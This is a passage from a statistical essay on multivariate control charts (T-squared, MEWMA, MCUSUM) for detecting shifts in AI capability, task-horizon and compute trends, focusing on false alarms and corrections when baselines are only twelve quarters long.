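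The last two columns differ in when the shift happens. Huh (2010), in *Multivariate EWMA Control Chart and Application to a Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, notes that earlier studies usually started the shift at the same time as the monitoring, whereas a real process tends to run in control for a while first. By the time the shift happens, the average has already moved away from zero, which on balance speeds up detection slightly.

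The textbook *Multivariate Control Charts* has a worked example with simulated data. Four series shift by a distance of 1.02 after ten in-control observations, and the chart signals seven observations later. This run was fairly lucky, since Knoth calculates that the chart takes 11.4 observations on average to detect a shift of distance 1 in four series after a quiet period.

In simulations by Nidsunkid and colleagues, Crosier's MCUSUM with k = 0.5 performed almost identically to the MEWMA when monitoring three series. Lowry and colleagues also found that the MEWMA performs similarly to multivariate CUSUM charts, and Bersimis and colleagues call it at least as good as Crosier's vector chart and MC1.

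The difference may be larger with many series. For a shift of distance 1, the figures are as follows:

| Number of series | T-squared | MEWMA, r = 0.1 | MEWMA, least favourable start, best r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.9 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 52.4 | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 12.2 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 92.5 | 15.9 | 20.4 |

With twenty series, the MEWMA takes 20.2 observations, according to program output in Knoth's manual, while Crosier's chart takes 27, as calculated by Chen and colleagues. With two series, the charts are about equal. The comparison isn't quite fair, since r = 0.1 is close to the best value for this shift and k = 0.5 may not be the best with twenty series. For a monitor with three series, these numbers give no good reason to prefer one chart with memory over the other. However, the exact covariance makes the MEWMA easier to design for a fixed period, which may be enough reason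 to choose it for someone who has no chart in place.

### Inertia

Memory delays detection when the average lies on the opposite side of zero from a change just before it begins. New residuals then have to cancel the old ones before the average starts to move towards the limit. This delay is called inertia.

Suppose capabilities have been lagging and the average stands at (−0.5, −0.5, 0), which is just inside the limit of 10.79 with the long-run covariance. If the index and the horizon then jump to one standard deviation above trend and stay there, the average takes about four quarters to return to zero, and the alarm comes in quarter eleven instead of quarter seven. The alarm on Crosier's chart is also delayed from quarter seven to quarter eleven if its accumulated vector is just inside the limit in the direction opposite to the jump.

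The delay is shorter for an acceleration. With the same unfavourable start and residuals that grow by half a standard deviation a quarter, the MEWMA signals in quarter six instead of five. T-squared uses only the current quarter's data, so it signals in quarter five whatever the start. Healy's one-direction CUSUM also avoids most of the delay, because its sum cannot fall below zero.

Another measure of inertia is the largest residual vector a single quarter can have without raising an immediate alarm. For T-squared, its statistical distance is 3.6. For the long-run MEWMA with r = 0.1, it is 7.5 if the average is at zero and 14.3 if the average is at the limit on the opposite side. A quarter that extreme would be obvious in the raw data, but the chart would not signal. Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024), who examined inertia in EWMA charts in detail, describe it as a major concern to engineers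 and statisticians.

On the strength of such worst cases, Lowry and colleagues advise always running a T-squared chart alongside a multivariate CUSUM or EWMA chart.

Knoth is less worried about inertia because the worst case is unlikely. It requires the average to be near its limit and to point away from the coming shift, which becomes even less likely as the number of series grows. Even from the least favourable start, an MEWMA with a suitable r takes 14.2 quarters to detect a shift of distance 1 in three series, compared with 52.4 for T-squared. Inertia is therefore a poor reason to use T-squared alone when small shifts matter.

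That argument assumes that quarters are independent, which may not be true of AI series. Because of the sawtooth in the best score, residuals tend to be low just before a release. An MEWMA of the index with r = 0.1, started at the beginning of 2022, would have stood at −0.2 at the end of that year, one quarter before GPT-4 appears in the table. If the index and the horizon both started from −0.2, the alarm for the lasting step would come in quarter nine instead of seven. An unfavourable start is probably more common for AI trends than Knoth's calculation suggests, though a moderately unfavourable one delays the alarm by only a quarter or two.

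### Running T-squared and the MEWMA together

As with a pair of CUSUMs, giving each chart an ARL of about 400 keeps the overall ARL at about 200. For three series, the T-squared limit is then 14.3 and the long-run MEWMA limit is about 12.5, interpolated from Knoth's published limits.

In the noiseless example, the higher limit delays the alarm for the lasting step from seven quarters to eight, but doesn't delay it for any of the four slopes in the earlier table. In return, the pair can catch sudden splits. If the index jumps to +2 and the horizon falls to −2, T-squared still has more than an 80% chance of signalling in the first quarter. Without noise, the MEWMA alone would need two quarters, or four from the least favourable start. If the split lasts only one quarter, the MEWMA would probably never signal, because its statistic would reach just 3.8.

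Adding the T-squared chart does little to shorten the delay that inertia causes when shifts are modest. With the higher limit, T-squared has only about a 3% chance per quarter of detecting the lasting shift of (1, 1, 0), so if the MEWMA's average starts on the wrong side, the monitor will usually still have to wait for the MEWMA to signal. A larger r would shorten that wait. The monitor can also plot each series' average to see whether it is on the wrong side before a shift occurs.

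The pair is a reasonable choice for someone following three AI series, because nobody knows whether the next change will be a slow acceleration or a sudden split. There is less reason to use both charts if the only concern is an acceleration as fast as the one in 2024, which T-squared alone would detect about as quickly.

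## Why a covariance matrix from a short series raises false alarms

The limits so far are for a known trend and covariance matrix Σ, but after 12 quarters the monitor has only a fitted trend and an estimated matrix, S. Putting S into the T-squared formula for three series and keeping the limit of 12.84 gives a false alarm in about 7.5% of quarters instead of 0.5%. Extrapolating the fitted trend raises the false alarm rate to about 19% one year after the baseline ends and 30% after two years. With six series, the rate exceeds 50% by the end of the first year.

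Statisticians have known about the problem for decades, but many studies of control charts still assume known parameters, as Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) note in their review *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*.

### How errors in S inflate T-squared

Suppose that in the three-series example the baseline gives the right standard deviations but puts every correlation at 0.8 instead of 0.6. Errors of this size are common, because a correlation estimated from 12 quarters has a standard error of about 0.2. In a later quarter, the index is 1.2 standard deviations above trend, the horizon is 1.2 below, and compute is on trend. With the true matrix, T² is 7.2, which about one in 15 in-control quarters would reach. With the estimated matrix, it is 14.4, and the chart raises an alarm.

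If the correlations estimated from the baseline had been 0.4 instead, T² would have been 4.8. So an error of 0.2 in one direction doubles T², while the same error in the other direction reduces it by only a third. Errors in S therefore don't cancel out, even if both directions are equally likely.

The eigenvalues of the matrix, which are the variances of the series' principal components, help explain this. In the example, the component in which all three series move together has a variance of 2.2, and the two in which they diverge each have a variance of 0.4. T² divides the squared distance along each component by its variance, so a small eigenvalue means a large weight.

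For any direction chosen in advance, S gives the right variance on average. But the smallest eigenvalue of S is the variance in the direction where the data happened to vary least over those 12 quarters, and the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue of S averages less than 0.25, compared with a true value of 0.4. Inverting S turns this underestimate into a weight that is much too large.

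Regression explains the average size of the error. Each diagonal entry of S<sup>−1</sup> is 1 divided by the variance left in one series after the best linear prediction from the others. In a short baseline, that prediction partly fits noise, so the leftover variance is too small and the entry is too large.

Suppose first that the series have constant means, as in a factory, so that S has m − 1 degrees of freedom. Predicting one series from the other p − 1 uses up p − 1 of them. With 12 quarters and three series, nine degrees of freedom remain, but S still divides by 11, so the leftover variance averages 9/11 of its true value. Taking the reciprocal adds a further bias, because reciprocals exaggerate low estimates more than high ones. With nine degrees of freedom, this bias is a factor of 9/7. The two factors multiply to 11/9 × 9/7 = 11/7, or 1.57. In general, the average of S<sup>−1</sup>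 over all possible baselines is

$$E[S^{-1}]=\frac{m-1}{m-p-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

For six series and 12 quarters, the factor is 2.75. S then has p(p + 1)/2 = 21 distinct entries, estimated from only 12 observations of each series. If S has fewer degrees of freedom than there are series, it has no inverse, and the monitor can't calculate T².

The same factor appears in other fields. *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* derives it for statistical model fitting, where it makes confidence regions too small. *Putting the Precision in Precision Cosmology* (2012) attributes the bias to occasional very large values in the inverse, which have no equally small values to balance them. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) uses the factor to calculate how precisely a time series can show that a system is close to instability.

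The factor is the same for every fixed set of residuals. With three series and 12 quarters, S inflates T² by 57% on average, whether the residuals show a joint rise or a split.

### The exact distribution and the real false alarm rate

Dividing T² by 1.57 would correct its average, but the false alarm rate would still be about 2.5%, five times the intended rate. The rate stays high because S<sup>−1</sup> is noisy as well as too large, and false alarms depend on the upper tail of T². Correcting the rate therefore requires the whole distribution of T².

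For a new observation from an in-control process, Bersimis and colleagues give the exact result:

$$T^2\sim\frac{p(m+1)(m-1)}{m(m-p)}\,F_{p,\,m-p}.$$

The F distribution describes the ratio of two independent variance estimates, here with p and m − p degrees of freedom. The factor (m + 1)/m allows for the error in the baseline mean, and the rest of the formula allows for the error in S. As m grows, the scaled F distribution approaches the chi-squared distribution used for the earlier limits.

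With m = 12 and p = 3, the multiplier is 3.97, so T² exceeds the chi-squared limit of 12.84 when F exceeds 3.23. This has a probability of 7.5%, though the limit is meant to give 0.5%. The table gives the real false alarm rate for other baselines when the chi-squared limit is set for 0.5%.

| Baseline observations | Three series (limit 12.84) | Six series (limit 18.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5% | 30% |
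| 20 | 3.4% | 11% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Even with 100 quarters (25 years) of data, the false alarm rate for three series is more than 1.5 times the intended rate. Most of the excess comes from estimating the covariance matrix. With 12 quarters and three series, estimating only the means would raise the rate from 0.5% to 0.8%, while estimating only the matrix would raise it to 6.3%.

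These rates don't depend on the true correlations or variances. Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon (2005), in *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated*, proved this for the whole distribution of in-control run lengths, assuming independent, normally distributed observations. The table therefore applies whether the AI series have a correlation of 0.3 or the example's 0.6. It would need adjusting for series with serial correlation, which usually contain less information than the same number of independent quarters.

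The problem is not visible in the baseline quarters. They were used to calculate S, so their T² values follow a different distribution, which Bersimis and colleagues also give. Its maximum is (m − 1)²/m, or 10.1 for 12 quarters, so no baseline quarter can reach the limit of 12.84, however unusual it was. With three series, T² averages 2.75 over the baseline and 5.1 in the quarters after it, even if nothing changes. Someone who plots both periods on one chart will see low values followed by a jump, and could easily mistake the jump for a change in AI progress.

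### The error from extrapolating a trend

The textbook formula assumes that each series has a constant mean, which is reasonable for a machine set to make bolts of one length. An AI trend also has a slope, and a small error in the estimated slope makes the forecast error grow every quarter.

Take one series with independent noise of variance σ² around a straight line. After fitting the line to quarters 1 to m, the monitor extends it to a later quarter t<sub>0</sub>. The residual in that quarter contains new noise plus the error in the extended line, so its variance is hσ², where

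$$h=1+\frac{1}{m}+\frac{(t_0-\bar t)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{m}(t-\bar t)^2}.$$

The 1 represents the noise in the new observation, 1/m the error in the line's height at the middle of the baseline, and the last term the error in its slope. For a baseline of 12 quarters, the midpoint t̄ is 6.5 and the sum in the denominator is 143, so h is 1 + 0.083 + 90.25/143 = 1.71 in quarter 16 and 2.36 in quarter 20.

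For several series, the monitor fits a multivariate regression, with one line per series and the same dates for all of them:

$$Y=XB+E.$$

Y has one row per quarter and one column per series. Each row of X contains a 1 and the quarter's number, B contains the intercepts and slopes, and the rows of E are independent noise vectors with covariance Σ. Least squares estimates B by B̂ = (X′X)<sup>−1</sup>X′Y. With x<sub>0</sub> = (1, t<sub>0</sub>)′, the residual vector in the new quarter is

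$$e_0=\varepsilon_0-(\hat B-B)'x_0,$$

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the new noise. The two terms are independent, and the second has covariance x<sub>0</sub>′(X′X)<sup>−1</sup>x<sub>0</sub> Σ. Adding them gives a covariance of hΣ, because 1 + x<sub>0</sub>′(X′X)<sup>−1</sup>x<sub>0</sub> is the same h as before. The shared dates mean that one number multiplies every variance and covariance.

Fitting a line to each series leaves m − 2 degrees of freedom for S. With normal noise, S is also independent of both B̂ and the new quarter. These are the conditions for Hotelling's distribution, so

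$$\frac{T^2}{h}\sim\frac{p(m-2)}{m-p-1}\,F_{p,\,m-p-1}.$$

If X contains only the column of ones, h becomes 1 + 1/m, S has m − 1 degrees of freedom, and the same steps give the textbook formula. The next table shows the false alarm rate for a 12-quarter baseline with a fitted trend and the same chi-squared limits.

| Quarter | Variance factor h | Three series | Six series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.38 | 14% | 46% |
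| 16 | 1.71 | 19% | 56% |
| 20 | 2.36 | 30% | 69% |
| 24 | 3.22 | 42% | 80% |

A three-series chart raises an average of 3.2 false alarms over quarters 13 to 24, compared with the 0.06 expected at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per quarter.

The two sources of error reinforce each other. In quarter 16, extrapolating the trend would give a false alarm rate of 5.8% if Σ were known, and estimating Σ would give 7.3% if the trend were known. Together they give 19%. By quarter 20, the average in-control T² is 11.8, just below the limit.

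Extrapolation error also weakens one of the alarms in Epoch AI's index. With the nine-quarter baseline from early 2022 to early 2024, the best score in 2024 Q3 was 3.2 standard deviations above trend, but only 2.4 after allowing for the error in the extended line. With seven degrees of freedom, a gap that large in either direction has a probability of about 4%, and even that figure assumes the nine quarters are independent. The later evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is good, but this score was weak evidence at the time.

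Doubling the number of quarters in the baseline divides the variance of the fitted slope by about eight. For AI series, though, the extra quarters would come from a period when progress may have followed a different trend.

### Charts with memory accumulate the same error

The MEWMA chart averages away noise, but not an error in the baseline trend, because the same error affects every later residual.

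In the three-series example, the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.084 standard deviations a quarter. The slowest acceleration in the earlier comparison of charts was 0.1 standard deviations a quarter, which the MEWMA detects in quarter 12 of monitoring. An ordinary error in the slope therefore looks almost the same as the slow acceleration the chart is meant to detect.

The same regression gives the size of the effect. The MEWMA with r = 0.1, the exact covariance and the limit of 11.74 should have a false alarm rate of 0.83% in each quarter. In quarter 20, after eight quarters of monitoring, noise contributes 0.043 to the variance of the average, in units of one quarter's variance. The trend error adds 0.279, more than six times as much. The next table shows how often an in-control process would be above the limit.

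| Chart and what the monitor has to estimate | Quarter 16 | Quarter 20 |
|---|---|---|
| T-squared, trend only | 5.8% | 14% |
| T-squared, trend and Σ | 19% | 30% |
| MEWMA, trend only | 29% | 67% |
| MEWMA, trend and Σ | 44% | 75% |

A control limit for a fixed monitoring period therefore has to account for the error in the estimated trend. If it doesn't, the MEWMA is a worse choice than T-squared for a 12-quarter baseline. Crosier's MCUSUM has the same weakness because it also accumulates the trend error. Its allowance k absorbs some of this error at first, but the error from a wrong slope grows over time and eventually exceeds any fixed k.

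Estimating a constant mean causes a milder version of the problem. Over a long run, noise gives the MEWMA a variance of 1/19, while the error in a mean estimated from 12 quarters has a variance of 1/12. A smaller r smooths out more of the noise but doesn't reduce the baseline error, so it requires a longer baseline. In some designs, the MEWMA needs more than 2,500 baseline samples to perform as intended.

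Champ and Jones-Farmer (2007), in *Properties of Multivariate Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, used simulation to compare T-squared, MEWMA and several MCUSUM charts. They showed that, if the covariance matrix stays in control, a shift in the mean affects the run lengths of most of these charts only through its statistical distance. This makes it simpler to study charts for a constant mean, but an error in a fitted slope causes a shift that grows over time.

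For one series, Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimation can make false alarms much more frequent and also make the chart less sensitive to real changes. Both can happen because estimated baselines err in different directions. In the three-series example, a split of +2 in the index and −2 in the horizon has a T² of 20.0 with the true matrix. If the baseline puts the correlations at 0.4, T² falls to 13.3, barely above the limit, so noise would often hide the split.

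### One baseline and the average over baselines

The rates in the tables are averages over all the baselines the process could have produced, but someone monitoring AI trends has only one. Once that baseline is fixed, the errors in S are fixed too, and they affect every later quarter.

*On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) describes this as variation between practitioners. Two people who monitor the same process with the same method but different baseline samples get charts with different false alarm rates. The rate for a given baseline is the conditional false alarm rate, and for a memoryless chart the conditional ARL is 1 divided by that rate.

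The wrong correlations from the start of this section show how much two charts can differ even when the trend and the standard deviations are exactly right. In this example, the true correlation is 0.6 and the limit is 12.84.

| Estimated correlation | Conditional false alarm rate | Conditional ARL | Chance of a false alarm in 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 330 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 200 | 6% |
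| 0.8 | 5.3% | 19 | 48% |

If half of all baselines gave 0.4 and half gave 0.8, the conditional ARLs would average about 174, close to the intended 200, so the design would look nearly right. But the false alarm rate would average 2.8%, more than five times the target, and the chance of a false alarm within 12 quarters would average 26% instead of 6%.

The averages disagree because the average of 1/a is not 1 divided by the average of a, where a is the conditional false alarm rate. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, use this inequality to explain mathematically why an acceptable average ARL can coexist with many badly performing charts. As with Knoth's variance chart, a few charts with very long runs can outweigh many with short ones in the average.

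With a single series, estimating the standard deviation from few observations can raise the average ARL while making early false alarms more common. Suppose an analyst knows the mean but estimates the standard deviation from 12 observations, and sets two-sided limits for a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The median chart has a conditional ARL of about 154, but one chart in ten has an ARL below 22 and one in ten has an ARL above 2,300. The average is about 6,800, or 34 times the target of 200. Yet averaged over baselines, the chance of a false alarm in the first 12 quarters is about 15%, compared with the intended 6%.

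According to Jiang and Yang, Quesenberry found the same pattern in simulations of charts for single observations and for averages of small samples. Estimated limits could make early false alarms more likely even where the average run length (ARL) rose.

With several series, the ARL is more likely to fall, since S tends to understate at least one of the variances that matter. Dovoedo and Chakraborti, in *Effect of Phase I Sample Size*, simulated a variant of the MEWMA that uses only the direction of each standardised observation, not its length. With small baselines and limits meant for an ARL of 200, the actual ARL was 107 in one case with two series and 91 in one with three. Each figure is an average over 10,000 simulated runs, each with a new baseline. They cite both of Champ's studies with Jones-Farmer for the same drop in the ARL on the T-squared, MEWMA and MCUSUM charts.

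The ARL of 91 instead of 200 is again an average over baselines. For the ordinary MEWMA, almost all conditional ARLs can lie below the intended value, in which case nearly every monitor gets too many false alarms. The problem persists even with fairly large baselines.

Recommended baseline lengths vary with the chart and with what the designer wants to guarantee. Quesenberry recommended about 300 observations for a chart of single measurements. Does and colleagues object that this figure makes the chart perform well only on average and ignores the variation between practitioners. Guaranteeing performance close to the known-parameter case takes far more data, they say, citing work on variance charts that needed several thousand observations. Knoth recommends at least 100 baseline samples of five measurements each for an EWMA chart of the variance, even after widening the limits to allow for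 estimation.

With quarterly data, collecting 300 observations would take 75 years and collecting 2,500 would take 625 years. Monthly data would shorten the wait only if each month brought new information, and new AI models don't arrive often enough for that. Anyone monitoring AI trends therefore has to adapt the chart to a short baseline.

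## Ways to correct a chart built on a short baseline

The most direct way to correct excess false alarms is to raise the control limit. The new limit is easy to calculate from the exact distributions for an estimated trend and covariance matrix, but with 12 quarters of data it is so high that only very large changes reach it. The other corrections are meant to recover some sensitivity by estimating fewer parameters or adding data as they arrive.

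### Wider limits

For series with constant means, *Multivariate Control Charts* gives a limit based on the F distribution. With 12 baseline observations and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the limit is 34.6 instead of 12.84 for three series, and 132 instead of 18.55 for six.

An extrapolated trend needs a higher limit still, and one that rises every quarter. For three series it is 50 in quarter 13, 62 in quarter 16 and 85 in quarter 20. It is simpler to plot T²/h, where h is the variance factor for extrapolation, because the limit then stays the same:

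$$\frac{T^2}{h}>\frac{p(m-2)}{m-p-1}\,F_{0.995;\,p,\,m-p-1}.$$

For three series and 12 quarters, the right-hand side is 36.0. The next table shows how the limit grows with the number of series. Its last two columns show how far all the series must rise together, in standard deviations of each, to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm in quarter 16 when every correlation is 0.6.

| Series | Limit, all known | Limit for T²/h, 12 quarters | Joint rise needed, all known | Joint rise needed, 12 quarters |
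|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.88 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 10.60 | 22.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 12.84 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 18.55 | 174 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

A short baseline also makes splits harder to detect, though they are still easier to detect than joint rises. If the index rises and the horizon falls by the same amount, each has to move 2.9 standard deviations for a 50% chance of an alarm in quarter 16, compared with 1.5 when the chart's parameters are known. Estimating the parameters from the baseline lowers the chance of an alarm from 87% to 18% for a shift of (+2, −2, 0), and from 18% to 3% for a joint rise of two standard deviations.

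A monitor who wants at most a 10% chance of any false alarm in 12 quarters can use a lower limit. The quarters are dependent because they share one baseline, but Nguyen and Wang's bound holds under any dependence. A false-alarm rate of 0.83% per quarter is therefore enough, which lowers the limit for T²/h to 30.3. An ARL target is harder to meet because, with a shared baseline, the ARL is no longer simply one divided by the false-alarm rate. Champ and colleagues provide corrected limits for ARL targets.

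The limit of 36.0 also works for the MEWMA, because its average is a linear combination of residuals. The only change is to replace h with the total variance of the average, including the error in the trend. In quarter 20 of the example, with r = 0.1, that variance is 0.32. A lasting rise in the index and the horizon must then be 3.3 standard deviations to have an even chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 5.1 for T-squared. With a known trend and matrix, the MEWMA would usually have detected a rise of one standard deviation by then.

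Dividing T² by h makes slow accelerations very hard to detect. Suppose the index and the horizon each gain an extra 0.1 standard deviations a quarter, only slightly more than the standard error of the fitted slope. The chance that T²/h exceeds its limit in any one quarter never gets much above 3%, however long monitoring continues.

The corrected chart can still detect an acceleration as steep as Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. If the acceleration affected both the index and the horizon, the chance of an alarm would first reach 50% in the fifth quarter at 0.9 standard deviations a quarter, and in the ninth quarter at 0.6. With known parameters and no noise, T-squared signals in the third or fourth quarter.

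Research on short production runs offers limited help because a short run can follow a long baseline. Lee, Tan and colleagues design an MEWMA for a fixed number of inspections in *The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average chart for monitoring short production runs*, which suits a 12-quarter monitoring period. The chart in Tran (2026), *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, monitors the ratio of two measurements over a short run, but it needs at least 100 baseline samples to keep the in-control run length within about 1% of its target.

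### Limits that hold for most baselines

The F-based limit gives the right false alarm rate on average over all possible baselines. Someone with only one baseline may prefer a limit that would work for, say, 90% of them. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, find such a limit by simulation:

1. Estimate the in-control distribution from the real baseline.
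2. Draw many artificial baselines of the same length from that estimate.
3. Set up a chart on each artificial baseline and find the limit it needs to meet the target. This is possible because the simulation's true distribution is known.
4. Compare each of these limits with the one an analyst would have chosen by ignoring estimation error.
5. Raise the limit on the real chart by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of cases.

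In a test on a CUSUM for one series, with 50 baseline observations and a target ARL of 100, only about half of the uncorrected charts reached the target, and more than a fifth had an ARL below 50. With the correction, about 90% reached the target, and the charts were only slightly slower to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The technique also works well for the MEWMA.

The artificial baselines can come from a fitted normal distribution or from resampling the real observations. Resampling handles non-normal data better, but Gandy and Kvaløy advise against it for memoryless charts with small baselines, because those charts depend on the tails of the distribution. A baseline of twelve quarters contains almost no information about the part of the tail where an event should happen once in 200 quarters.

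For T-squared with normal noise, the simulation is exact even with 12 quarters. The in-control behaviour of the chart doesn't depend on the true trend or covariance matrix, so the analyst can simulate three uncorrelated series with no trend and apply the result to the real ones.

For the one-sided sum from the T-squared section, we can calculate how much the guarantee raises the limit without running a simulation. Let U be the sum of the residuals divided by the standard deviation of that sum in the baseline. With fixed weights, U/√h follows a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and has a limit of 3.17, so the limit for U is 3.17√h. The next table compares these limits for U with those that keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.5% for 90% of baselines.

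| Quarter | Limit for U, right on average | Limit for U, right for 90% of baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The 90% guarantee at first requires a higher limit than correcting the average false-alarm rate does, but by quarter 20 it no longer does. By then, a minority of baselines have slopes so wrong that they produce false alarms almost continually. These baselines account for most of the average false-alarm rate, so a limit that corrects the average has to be high enough for them too, while the guarantee excludes the worst tenth of baselines.

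Guarantees have greater drawbacks when the trend isn't the main source of error. Knoth calls them very conservative, and adds that a probability statement about an ARL that is itself random is hard to explain to the chart's users. Wendler, Beruvides and Tercero Gómez likewise note in *Calibration of a joint monitoring scheme with cautious parameter learning* that guarantees reduce power when the baseline is small.

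Restoring the average ARL is the one correction to avoid, because it can lower the limits. Knoth cites published results for a variance chart adjusted this way. With ten baseline samples, the chart took an average of 13.1 samples to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation, compared with 22.6 when the baseline was known perfectly. The chart built on ten samples was faster only because its limits were tighter, which also caused more early false alarms.

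Corrections reduce the amount of data a chart needs. Jiang and Yang report that Albers and Kallenberg's corrected limits cut the number of observations needed for a single-series chart from about 300 to about 40. They warn that the figure of 40 applies to one chart and one accuracy criterion, and they find no minimum baseline that suits every case. Collecting even 40 observations of quarterly AI data would take ten years.

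### Estimating fewer numbers

Dropping series is the simplest way to reduce the number of unknowns. In the three-series example, a monitor who keeps only the index can detect a joint rise of 4.6 standard deviations, while one who keeps all three series can only detect a rise of 5.6 or more. But a single series can't show capabilities and compute diverging.

A weighted sum of the series works better because it uses all three but has only one variance to estimate. In quarter 16 it has an even chance of detecting a joint rise of 3.5 standard deviations. The analyst should fix the weights before looking at the baseline, for example by deciding how many index points count as much as one doubling of the horizon. If the weights come from the baseline's own standard deviations, the t limit is only approximate.

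To also catch splits, the monitor can assume that every pair of series has the same correlation. T-squared then separates into the squared sum and a disagreement term, which in the example is 2.5 times the sum of the squared distances of the residuals from their average. If the standard deviations are also equal, the baseline provides 20 degrees of freedom for estimating the variance behind the disagreement term, and a small eigenvalue cannot appear by chance in a single direction. The limit for this term divided by h is 14.0, not far above the limit of 10.6 when all the parameters are known.

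With the false alarm rate shared equally between the two parts, the limits are 3.58 for U/√h and 16.4 for the disagreement term divided by h. In quarter 16, the pair has an even chance of detecting a joint rise of 3.9 standard deviations or a split of about 2.3, both smaller than for the corrected T-squared chart. These are best-case figures, because index points and doublings must first be standardised, and errors in the standard deviations add some false alarms. The assumption of equal correlations may also be wrong. If the index and the horizon are more closely correlated with each other than with compute, ordinary movements in compute will look like disagreement too often.

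A more drastic option is to ignore the correlations and estimate only the variances. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) does this for processes with many more series than observations, where S has no inverse. The chart then adds up the squared standardised residuals. The correlations still affect the control limit, even though the statistic leaves them out. For three series with known variances, the limit at a 0.5% false-alarm rate is 12.84 if they are uncorrelated, but 18.2 if every correlation is 0.6.

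This chart misses different shifts than T-squared does. With known variances and the limit of 18.2, it detects a joint rise of two standard deviations 32% of the time, compared with 18% for T-squared. But it detects the (+2, −2, 0) split only 8% of the time, compared with 87% for T-squared. Someone worried mainly about a general acceleration might accept that, though the directed sum is even better at detecting one.

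Shrinkage is a compromise between the full matrix and a simpler one. It replaces S with

$$S^*=(1-w)\,S+w\,D,$$

where D is a simple target, such as S with all its covariances set to zero, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived widely used formulas that estimate the best weight from the data.

The earlier baseline, with every correlation estimated at 0.8 instead of 0.6, gave a T² of 14.4 for residuals of (1.2, −1.2, 0), twice the true value of 7.2. Shrinkage with w = 0.3 lowers the correlations to 0.56 and T² to 6.5. For the baseline with correlations estimated at 0.4, the same shrinkage lowers T² from 4.8 to 4.0. The two T² values are now much closer together, but the first is about 10% too low and the second 44% too low.

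Shrinkage also changes the distribution of T², so neither 12.84 nor the F-based limit is correct. The analyst has to find a new limit by simulation, repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of w, for every artificial baseline. Unlike the limit for ordinary T², this limit depends on the true correlations. A cautious analyst would run the simulation for a range of correlations, perhaps 0.3 to 0.8, and use the highest limit.

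### Charts that keep learning

A self-starting chart has no separate baseline period. It tests each new observation against estimates from all the earlier ones, then adds it to the data. Konstantinos Bourazas (2026), in a set of course slides on *Statistical Process Control*, gives the formula for one series with a constant mean:

$$Q_n=\Phi^{-1}\!\left[F_{n-2}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\frac{x_n-\bar x_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}}\right)\right].$$

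Here x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the first n − 1 observations, F is the cumulative t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts the resulting probability into a normal z-score. The conversion makes the score less extreme when there are fewer earlier observations. For example, an observation 4.5 estimated standard deviations above the mean scores 2.2 if it is the fifth, but 3.2 if it is the thirteenth.

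Hawkins and Maboudou-Tchao (2007), in *Self-starting multivariate exponentially weighted moving average control charting*, extended the idea to several series. Dogu and Kim (2020) describe the steps in *Self-starting single control charts for multivariate processes*. The analyst predicts the second series from the first, and the third from the first two, using coefficients estimated from earlier observations, then applies the same conversion to the prediction errors. For three series, the first complete vector comes from the fifth observation, or from the sixth if the analyst also fits a slope.

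If the original data are normal and independent, the converted vectors are independent, uncorrelated and exactly standard normal in control. Every chart designed for known parameters can therefore use its published limit. For example, Crosier's MCUSUM has the intended ARL of 200 with a limit of 6.88. This is an advantage over a fixed baseline, where errors in the trend accumulate in any chart with memory.

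The weakness is that an undetected change becomes part of the estimates, which Bourazas calls shift absorption. The problem is worst early on, when each new observation has a large effect, and fitting a trend makes it much worse. Suppose a series steps up by one standard deviation after 12 quarters and stays there. After four more quarters, a running mean has moved 25% of the way to the new level. A refitted straight line predicts a value 85% of the way there for the next quarter, because the recent high values also tilt the line upwards.

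An acceleration stays visible a little longer when the line is refitted every quarter. If the series starts to gain an extra 0.5 standard deviations a quarter, residuals from the fixed baseline reach 2.5 standard deviations in the fifth quarter and 4.5 in the ninth. Refitting the line every quarter reduces them to 1.4 and 1.6. The monitor has only a short time to detect the acceleration before these smaller residuals level off.

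In simulations by Dogu and Kim, a self-starting chart took longer to detect a change that came early. In one case with two series, the mean of one rose by half a standard deviation and the standard deviation of the other rose by 50%. The chart took 19 observations on average to detect this after 1,000 in-control observations, but 118 after only 50. The gap was smaller for a larger change. When both means rose by one standard deviation and both standard deviations by 50%, the chart took 6 observations on average after 1,000 in-control observations and 9 after 50.

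One partial remedy is to start from an informative prior, a distribution that summarises what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Bourazas notes that the prior anchors the estimates, so a change shifts them less. For AI trends, a good prior is hard to find. A published doubling time for the horizon, for example, usually comes from the same models as the baseline, so using it would count the evidence twice.

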